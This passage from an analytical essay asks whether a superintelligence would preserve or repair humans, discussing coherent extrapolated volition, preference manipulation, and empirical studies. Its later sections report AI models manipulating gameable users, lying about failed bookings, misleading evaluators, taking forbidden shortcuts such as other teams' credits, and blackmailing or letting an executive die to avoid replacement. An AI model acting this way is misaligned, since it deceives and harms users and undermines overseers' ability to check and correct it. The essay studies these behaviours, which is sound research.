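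The stations would take less than one part in 100 billion of the solid matter that Turchin thinks an AI could easily reach in the solar system, so he is asking the AI to give up very little. If it devoted a millionth of its resources to people and went on to control a galaxy, people would have the energy of 100,000 stars.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by his research institute, MIRI, Yudkowsky disputes the idea that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because there is so much else to use. He calculates that Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that share of the energy to leave a gap for Earth. This is like asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he would hand it over. If he gave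 $77 to every random cause, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and there are many more possible causes than that.

The reply works against arguments that rely only on the size of the solar system, and Yudkowsky claims no more than that for it. In the earlier resource model, an indifferent agent also took the people's region however much it had elsewhere. But the reply doesn't defeat an argument that gives the agent even a weak reason to want people alive. Yudkowsky notes that 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts per person, would keep everyone's bodies running "if Something wanted to do that". That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing the food on farms would take at least a hundred times as much.

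So the comparison is between two small quantities, the resources needed to keep people alive and what living people add. Suppose the agent has a trillion units of resources. Keeping everyone in space stations, at one part in 100 billion, would use 10 units, exactly what living people added in the example. Leaving Earth its sunlight would use 450. Even a small share of the agent's resources can easily be more than living people are worth to it.

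Turchin's argument looks stronger if the value of knowing about people also grows with the agent's resources. If living people could improve everything the agent did by one part in 10 billion, they would be worth 100 units to an agent with a trillion units, and 200 to one with two trillion. The space stations would then be worthwhile at any scale, but leaving Earth its sunlight wouldn't be. However, nobody has shown that people would be worth even that much, and if a colony could provide most of the improvement, the agent would have little reason to build stations for everyone else.

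An easygoing agent might not care about the difference. Yudkowsky doubts that such agents would last, because AI companies want systems that solve hard problems and would replace one that took a single solar panel into the woods and stopped. A lazy AI might also find that the easiest way to reach its goal was to build a servant that wasn't lazy. This is a prediction about what companies will build, and a tireless agent might still have some small liking for people among its goals.

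### What kind of life an agent would preserve

Turchin hopes for much more than survival. At a minimum, he wants ageing and disease cured, unbearable suffering prevented and people left free to do as they like. An agent could find people useful as evidence without providing any of this. If it kept them only as evidence, it could have the same reasons as a curious agent to leave their diseases, wars and errors alone. If it simulated the past to learn how civilisations develop, it would also have reason to reproduce the short lives and painful deaths.

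The agent could also revive someone from a scan for an afternoon, ask them about one decision, and then switch them off. If it only wanted an accurate answer, it would not need to solve the old philosophical problem of whether this was the same person.

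## Would an optimiser that cared about people repair their limits?

An agent that cared about people and studied them might well find that the main obstacles to their good were the limits of their own bodies and judgement. It couldn't remove these obstacles by removing the people, so it would have to repair those limits, which is much easier to justify for bodies than for minds.

### Repairing the body

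Almost everyone who falls ill wants to get better, so a caring agent would have an obvious reason to cure diseases and an even stronger reason to slow ageing. The table compares three repairs, each starting at age 30, in a population whose yearly risk of dying is one in 1,000 at that age and then doubles every eight years, as is typical.

| Repair | Age by which half the population has died |
|---|---|
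| None | 77 |
| Halve the risk of dying at every age | 85 |
| Slow ageing, so that the risk doubles every 16 years | 109 |
| Stop ageing, so that the risk stays at one in 1,000 | 723 |

Even halving every risk of death would add only about eight years to the average life, because ageing doubles the risk again in that time. Larger gains require changing how people age, so the agent would need to know why cells and organs fail and what else its intervention would affect. A treatment that made old cells divide again, for example, might also help tumours grow.

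Most people would probably welcome better health for longer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) treats ageing and death as a background rule of the world that its author would like to see reversed. Fewer people want very long lives. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults said they wouldn't want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Some may have pictured decades of extra frailty, but others may simply not have wanted to live that long. Some deaf people also see deafness as part of belonging to a community with its own language, and don't want it cured.

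A caring agent could handle these cases by offering treatment, letting people refuse it, and later asking those who accepted whether it had been worth having. Someone who has recovered from heart disease judges the cure by much the same values as before, so their answer is useful evidence. People's answers are less reliable when the treatment changes how they judge.

### What people would want if they judged better

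Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A. His helper knows the diamond is in box B, so giving Fred what he asked for wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even though he chose box A.

The helper could tell Fred where the diamond is, open both boxes, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make his mistake so that he takes more care next time. Only the last is meant to repair Fred's judgement. The others correct a single belief or get him the diamond without improving his judgement. So a caring agent can often work around human error without removing it.

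Fred's volition is easy to work out here because he lacks only one fact. It would be much harder to say what he would want done with a superintelligence if he came from an island where nobody had heard of computers. For such cases, Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence should first work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

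Each condition removes a different kind of error. Knowing more removes false beliefs, such as Fred's guess about the box. Thinking faster removes mistakes that come from too little thought, as when someone builds an elaborate contraption to reach a banana when another week of thought would have produced a simpler one. The third condition deals with desires that people reject in themselves. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. Fred says he is protecting others, but he is acting from hatred, which he himself thinks is never a reason to kill. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so his volition doesn't include the murder.

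"Coherent" means that the agent acts on wishes that agree across people once it has extrapolated them. It doesn't just count heads, since a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. Fred might want a banana tomorrow or might not, depending on things the agent can't foresee.
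- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the real Fred. At short distance he would readily agree, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

The greater these are, the less the agent should act on the extrapolation, though they should weaken a positive instruction more than a warning. Suppose there were an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. The agent shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake they have. When an early system can't tell what people would want, Yudkowsky wants it to leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

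Yudkowsky thinks a human helper shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in one another's lives in the name of helping. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that his most painful memories were of people acting on his behalf because they thought they knew better. He would allow a superintelligence more latitude because it might otherwise do something irreversible on the orders of someone who didn't understand what he was asking for.

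The proposal also discounts people's errors without necessarily removing them. Yudkowsky suggests that humanity's volition might set a small number of background rules and leave individuals to run their lives. People would then have time to grow wiser, until their votes matched their volition and could replace it. He doesn't want the system to argue with people or show them its reasoning in the meantime, because he thinks they should work out their own philosophies. That would prevent the system from steering people through argument, but it would also make its mistakes harder to spot.

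Mistakes are quite possible, because the proposal gives the system an aim but no method for achieving it. An agent can't tell people's errors from their wishes by watching behaviour alone, so it would need assumptions about how each mind works before extrapolating. Even a correct extrapolation might be unpleasant. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish on reflection, they might exclude the other 20%. He considers adding a "Last Judge" as a safeguard, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. But someone from 1800 might have rejected the year 2000 on seeing interracial marriages, so a judge's rejection wouldn't prove that the extrapolation was wrong.

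### Errors that may not be errors

The agent has to be sure that something is an error before discounting it. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people have limited time, information and computing power, and that theories of rational choice should allow for this. He called rationality within these limits bounded rationality. People often stop at the first option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing.

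A woman looking for a flat can view as many as she likes, but each viewing takes time and effort worth 2 to her. Each flat is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to her. Her best policy is to accept the first one worth at least 80. On average, she views five flats and accepts one worth 90, which leaves her with 90 − 10 = 80 after subtracting the effort of viewing. An observer who ignored that effort and saw her take a flat worth 85 when better ones were available might conclude that she was lazy or impatient.

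An agent that repaired only her shortcut, by making her hold out for a flat worth at least 98, would do her a lot of harm. She would need 50 viewings on average, which would use up 100 units to get a flat worth about 99, leaving her with −1. The agent could help by repairing the limit and making viewings a hundred times easier, so that each took only 0.02 units. Holding out for 98 would then be her best policy, and she would end up with 98 on average.

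The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further, arguing that a simple rule can beat a more complicated one if it fits the environment in which people use it. He calls this ecological rationality. He and Daniel Goldstein asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two-thirds of the Americans answered correctly, compared with all of the Germans, most of whom had hardly heard of San Antonio. The Germans could choose the city they recognised, and people tend to have heard of large cities. The rule fails when a place's fame doesn't reflect its size, as with a small town known for a nuclear accident.

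Some argue that even the framing effect can be rational. Someone who hears that a programme will save 200 people may reasonably take this to mean at least 200. The two descriptions in the disease problem then aren't equivalent, so people who change their minds between them aren't contradicting themselves. Experimenters disagree about how much of the effect this explains, since some still found it after making the numbers exact.

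Other apparent errors express commitments. A widow might refuse £1,000 for her wedding ring, although she would never pay £300 for an identical one, because hers is the one her husband gave her. Valuing things more because one owns them, which economists call the endowment effect, is often a mistake. But curing her of this inconsistency would take away something she cares about.

These examples count mainly against an agent that works through a textbook list of biases and removes each one. Yudkowsky's proposal can handle the ring, because the widow would presumably still want to keep it if she knew more and thought faster. The flat is harder, because a version of the woman who thought much faster might view every flat in the city, which would be bad advice for the real one. The agent would do better to ask what the faster thinker would want the slower one to do, a refinement the philosopher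 Peter Railton proposed in the 1980s. It would still need an accurate account of her limits, so it would have to understand them before deciding whether to repair them.

### When changing people is easier than satisfying them

An agent could care about people, in the sense of wanting to give them what they want, and still have a reason to manipulate them. If it scores well whenever people are satisfied, it can either change the world to suit their preferences or change the preferences themselves, which may be much less work.

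*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem. In its model, a person has a different reward function for each "cognitive state", rather than the one fixed reward function of standard reinforcement learning models. A cognitive state covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person rates what happens. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

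In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He starts out disliking them, and rates the first one at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the system does nothing, he drifts back to his original state. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 with the original Bob, and compare his ratings at the time with what he would have said at the start:

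| Conspiracy theories shown in a row | Total by Bob's ratings at the time | Total by Bob's original ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 |

A system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at each moment will make him a conspiracy theorist if it plans three or more steps ahead. The later Bob really is satisfied, so the system doesn't have to be wrong about his happiness to do this.

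Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the system looks far enough ahead and can earn a higher average score per step after changing the person than it ever could without doing so, every optimal plan changes the person, because a small gain repeated often enough will exceed any initial loss.

Shortening the system's plans doesn't solve the problem. A system that looks one step ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, but it will recommend clickbait, which gets a high rating now and leaves users disillusioned later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this. Longer planning lets the system account for the damage clickbait does, but it also makes slower influence worthwhile.

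The alternative is to change whose ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so and find faults in all of them:

| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It creates preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| The person's final preferences | It can manipulate freely, since no earlier objection counts |
| The person's initial preferences | It can stop the person from changing, or make a later self miserable |
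| The preferences the person would have had without the system | It can't help the person improve on them, and may still influence the person |
| Preferences at each moment, without altering how they develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's preferences at the next step only | It recommends clickbait, and can't plan |
| One set of preferences that the designers treat as correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change the person |
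| Only what every preference the person could come to have rates at least as highly as inaction | Often nothing but inaction qualifies |

Serving only a person's initial preferences can fail, even though a system that ignored later preferences would seem to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet but will hate it if he becomes one. A system that serves only his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will be unhappy throughout.

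They place coherent extrapolated volition in the seventh row, along with methods that correct for known biases, such as the one Evans and colleagues used. If the designers choose well, the objective has no further fault. But they can't tell from the numbers which choice is right. The same ratings Bob gave could describe a boy who hated his first piano lesson and loved all the later ones, and few people would object to those lessons.

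The strictest rule, in the last row, could also forbid a repair that someone wants. The smoker who wishes he could stop would like a treatment that ended his cravings. The rule forbids it if his craving self counts as one of his possible selves and rates the treatment below doing nothing.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote this paper and *The Off-Switch Game*, had discussed the problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020), Russell wants machines to try to satisfy human preferences while remaining unsure what they are and looking to people for guidance. People's irrationality complicates this. Russell thinks machines must understand enough about human cognition to recover the deeper preferences behind people's actions, according to SuperSummary's *Plot Summary*. He also warns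 that machines have an incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as social media algorithms already do.

Uncertainty about what people want doesn't remove that incentive. A machine that was unsure whether Bob liked conspiracy theories could ask him, or it could turn him into someone who definitely did. If it scored well by satisfying whatever he ended up wanting, changing him might earn it a higher score. The difficulty remains even when the system knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change, as Carroll and colleagues assume.

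*Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review of Russell's book, highlights his question of whether someone who prefers A to B could ever sensibly choose to prefer B instead. The logic of goal preservation implies that they usually couldn't. But people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting one. Bob didn't want conspiracy theories, and he didn't want to become someone who wanted them.

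An agent could therefore ask people beforehand which changes they would accept, and by what means. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such wishes directly, and think that adding them might help to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence. Asking first would let the agent treat the smoker and leave Bob alone. It wouldn't help Derek, who would ask to become a poet, and a skilful enough agent could influence people's views about acceptable changes before asking for them. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without an agreed theory of whose preferences should count.

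### Limiting what systems know about people

The knowledge a system would need to repair someone's mind would also let it steer that mind. Some researchers have therefore suggested building powerful systems with as little knowledge of human minds as possible.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system that knew nothing about people would be easier to check. Suppose half the transit networks it designs are good, and people approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then 90% likely to be good. If the system instead has a model of its judges that lets it make bad designs look as convincing as good ones, people will approve 90% of both, and their approval is worthless as evidence because an approved design is only 50% likely to be good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who revises from past papers instead of learning the subject. A milder version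 of the problem would remain in a system that knew nothing about people, because its developers might keep rejecting designs and adjusting the system until it produced something that fooled them.

Ignorance of human values would also make bugs less dangerous. If a programming error reverses the goal of a system that solves abstract puzzles, the system solves them badly. The same error in a system that represents what people want could give them what they most fear. And if a system accurately represents human values and cares about them, someone could try to control it by threatening the people it cares about.

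Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" is the best-known design of this kind. He later included a similar rule in a list of safety principles he wrote for a work of fiction. A forum user reposted the list as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. Under these principles, a machine working out how to build a molecular tool shouldn't reason about its operators at the same time. It also shouldn't model hostile minds, since a sufficiently detailed model of a blackmailer might succeed in blackmailing it.

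This is hard to reconcile with coherent extrapolated volition, for which Yudkowsky wanted a model of each person's mind as detailed as the extrapolation needed. The two proposals are compatible only as successive stages. People would first use a restricted machine for one limited, urgent task, and would attempt the more ambitious system only once they could trust it.

There are strong objections to restricting what a system knows. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves point out that it is hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want. A caring agent in particular couldn't do its job, because it couldn't find out whether the smoker wanted help. Christiano, in his comment on Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, doubts that people would give up so much usefulness for safety, or that they would gain much safety by doing so. If a system behaves well until it starts to think about people,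 he suspects that something is deeply wrong with it and will cause trouble in another way.

Carroll and colleagues also object that systems influence people whether or not anyone models the influence. A recommender rewarded for each click can learn by trial and error which posts change its users, without anything like a theory of psychology. Leaving preference change out of the model just makes it harder to notice. They compare this to trying to make a system fair by hiding people's race or sex from it, which often fails because other data reveal the same information.

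The restriction looks close to impossible for systems that learn from human text. A developer can try to filter out a narrow subject, such as how to grow a particular virus, but novels, emails, court records and recipes all contain evidence of what people believe, want and get wrong. A system needs some grasp of this to predict the next word. Even without extra training, Llama learned enough of it to rival the specialised psychological models.

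Arbital describes two ways to enforce the restriction, and neither suits such a system. The first is to have the system detect any problem that is turning into a problem about minds and send it to a small set of approved models. This requires a reliable test for when a calculation is about a mind, and nobody has one. The second is to build the system from algorithms its designers fully understand and have people approve each new subject before the system starts to model it. Nobody fully understands how today's language models work. Even if someone did, a system that took up a new subject involving people every second would soon overwhelm the people approving the subjects.

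The restriction is more realistic for narrow systems that learn from other kinds of data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from protein sequences and structures and doesn't need a theory of temptation. Tools like it could help a good deal with repairing bodies. They could help much less with dementia or chronic pain, where the result depends on what the patient thinks and feels, and hardly at all with irrationality. People would also have to decide for themselves how to use the tools. Kumar and Garrabrant note that giving people a very powerful system that doesn't represent their values won't necessarily lead to those values being realised.

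## What do present AI systems do with human weaknesses?

Language models learn a good deal about people from human text and can already predict many human choices. Most experiments on how they use this knowledge concern steering people. Much less research has examined whether they remove human weaknesses as obstacles, and most of the relevant evidence is about whether models bypass people's rules when those rules get in their way.

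### Learning who is easy to please

AI companies can train chatbots on their users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what such training does when some users reward bad behaviour. In one setting, a small language model acted as a therapist for users tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave a thumbs-up when the therapist encouraged them to give in. The rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

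The value of information explains why such a small group was enough. Suppose that, of 100 users, 2 give a thumbs-up only for encouragement and 98 only for good advice. A model would get 2 thumbs-up by encouraging everyone, 98 by giving everyone good advice, and 100 by telling the two groups apart. Knowing which group a user belongs to adds only 2 thumbs-up over giving everyone good advice, but the model can learn this just by reading what the user has written.

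The model learned by trial and error, as a recommender learns which posts earn clicks, and didn't have to decide to study people. The gameable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, but the results held when the researchers left out those hints. The model therefore needed only some sign of which group a user was in, not an understanding of why one group was vulnerable.

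Attempts to prevent this behaviour had mixed results. In another setting, where a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, the model learned to claim it had made the booking. When the researchers used a second AI system to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of travelling. Adding standard safety training did little to stop the harmful therapy, though it improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language.

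Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answer, but the result is a reason not to accept an agent's claim that it cares about people.

The users in these experiments were simulations that the researchers had told how to respond, but a milder problem has occurred with real people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The company said a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The flattery was general, however, so it doesn't show that the model picked out vulnerable users.

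A more capable system trained on approval could presumably find weaknesses that these small models missed, and plan further ahead than the one or two exchanges they were trained on. The experiments are less informative about an agent that no longer gains anything from human approval.

### Evaluators with too little time

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They build a reward model that imitates people's ratings, then train the language model to score well with it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder for real people to spot.

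They asked 35 people to check answers to questions about long passages, and 10 students to check computer programs. The evaluators didn't know whether a piece of work came from before or after the training. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators accepted their work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

| Task | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
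|---|---|---|
| Questions, with rewards based on ratings of this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, with rewards based on general chatbot ratings | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Each question had two possible answers, so evaluators guessing at random would have been wrong half the time. After the models underwent one kind of training, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but untrue.

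The main human weakness here was lack of time. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of roughly 4,000 words, which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Skimming is a sensible shortcut under those conditions. With more time, the evaluators would probably have caught many of the errors, but people checking a superintelligence's work might never have enough time.

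In the programming task, a pilot study had shown that evaluators usually tried only two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. It learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on harder cases. The programs also became harder to read. Because the researchers had built the evaluators' weakness into the reward, the model didn't have to discover it by observing people.

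Wen and colleagues also tested a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models in this study. Nobody had told these models to mislead anyone, so there may have been no hidden intention to detect.

### Why AI persuades better than experts

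By 2026 much stronger models were available, and researchers could compare them with people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or one of six language models. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows the change in agreement compared with a non-political chat.

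| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by 21 pence.

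The models seem to have won by writing more, and faster, than the debaters rather than by working out each person's weak spots. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half each, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, their advantage disappeared, at least against debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI. Slowing the models also cut the number of checkable factual claims they made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the average number of claims strongly predicted persuasion.

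Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person. Suppose each claim has an independent 5% chance of being the one that changes someone's mind. Twelve claims would then succeed 46% of the time, and 37 would succeed 85% of the time. A persuader who can make 37 claims therefore has little need to know the person well enough to pick the one argument that would work.

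The coached debaters did as well as the slowed models, even though they made fewer than five checkable claims per conversation and the models made about 12. The number of claims therefore can't be the whole explanation. The debaters may have used their claims differently, such as by choosing them better.

The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Almost nobody can check dozens of claims in a quarter of an hour, so an optimiser could exploit this limit without studying anyone individually. The experiments didn't compare models that knew a lot about a person with models that knew little, so they don't show whether such study would help.

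The same kind of conversation with an AI can correct people's beliefs or mislead them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories, and others in which it talked people into them.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. The participants had volunteered for paid conversations with strangers, and they had only a £1 bonus to give away. An optimiser that wanted one vote or one signature might need only a short conversation, but to keep people's cooperation for years, it would have to keep talking to them or find a more durable method.

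### Going round people's controls

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether models break rules when doing so is useful. It gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an approved method and a shortcut. In one task, a model had to keep a cloud service running when its team was short of credits. The model could reduce the service's needs and ask for a bigger budget, or take another team's credits without the finance department's approval.

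The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. How often they did so depended heavily on the conditions, as these four sets of 210 runs show:

| Shortcut | Approved method | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | Works | 4 |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | 37 |
| Permitted and useful | Works | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | Works | 1 |

Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the approved method failed, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none.

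The models were therefore much more likely to take a shortcut when it helped them, and most likely when the approved method was blocked, as one would expect if they treated shortcuts as a means to an end. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues set the goals, so the experiment doesn't show that agents with very different final goals would converge on the same behaviour. Taking credits without a signature is also much less serious than disarming people.

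*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested whether more training on rewards made OLMo-3 more inclined to seek power. OLMo-3 is a small model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. The last stage rewarded it for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. At each stage, the researchers gave it the same 76 prompts on topics such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself, and another AI system judged whether its replies showed power-seeking reasoning. The share of replies judged to show such reasoning rose from 25.0% before the model's training on rewards to 46.1% early in the last stage, then fell to 11.8% by the end.

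This result counts against the idea that optimising a model harder always makes it seek more power, but it is weak evidence about a superintelligence, partly because solving maths problems gives a model little practice at acquiring anything. The test also measured what the model wrote, not what it did. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of replies on average, and on 55% at the peak, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

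Researchers also disagree about experiments that produce much more alarming behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted all the signs made by another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

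Summerfield and colleagues think that some AI experiments prompt models in a similar way. In a well-known example, a model playing a company's assistant learned from emails that an employee was having an affair, and blackmailed him. In another simulation from the same study, many models let an executive who planned to replace them die by cancelling an emergency alert. The researchers acknowledged that the blackmail scenario put strong pressure on the model and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. Such experiments show that a model can choose blackmail, or let someone die in a simulation, but they provide little evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use.

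*SchemeArena* (2026) gives this criticism some support. Adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt raised the rate of scheming to between 74% and 81% in all four models tested, which suggests that much of the behaviour depends on the goal the researchers supply. This is reassuring about chatbots with no such goal, but less so about an optimiser, which has a goal by definition. *SchemeArena* also warns that future agents might infer goals from much weaker hints.

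The results from *Instrumental Choices* partly support both sides. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues avoided dramatic role-play and found that models rarely broke the rules when an honest method worked. But blocking the honest method, one of the features that critics object to in the blackmail scenario, had by far the largest effect on how often models broke the rules. Real agents will sometimes have no permitted way to reach their goal, and an agent whose goal people firmly opposed might be in that position most of the time.

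In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that was not designed to test for scheming. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from two AI safety organisations, found that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how they were being scored.

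### Separating study as a means from study as an end

None of these studies shows whether a model would investigate people for their own sake. The therapy chatbot received more reward by distinguishing between users, and OpenAI's agents could benefit from understanding the scorer. Because the knowledge was useful in both cases, an agent that valued knowledge as an end could have behaved the same way.

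An experiment could separate the two motives by adapting the comparison between useful and useless shortcuts. A model would arrange meetings for an office, with access to files about how each member of staff makes decisions. In some runs the files would help with the task, and in others the model would already have everything it needed and be told so. The researchers could also make reading the files use up time the model needed for the task.

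| Files about people | Agent that wants knowledge only as a means | Agent that also wants it as an end |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Reads them | Reads them |
| Useless, with time to spare | Might or might not read them | Reads them |
| Useless, with no time to spare | Doesn't read them | Reads them if it wants the knowledge enough |

The last row is the most informative. If a model read the files in that case, researchers could replace them with equally complicated files about the building's heating system. If the model gave up as much time to read those, its curiosity would be general and would give people no special protection.

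A model might also read useless files out of habit, because reading whatever was available usually helped in training. The researchers could check for this by offering it files that only repeated what it already knew. A model acting from habit would probably still read them, whereas a curious one would have no reason to. It would be harder to rule out that the model read about people because it suspected the information would be useful later. It would then still be studying them as a means to an end, and the researchers might mistake this for curiosity unless they could convince the model that it would never deal with those people again.
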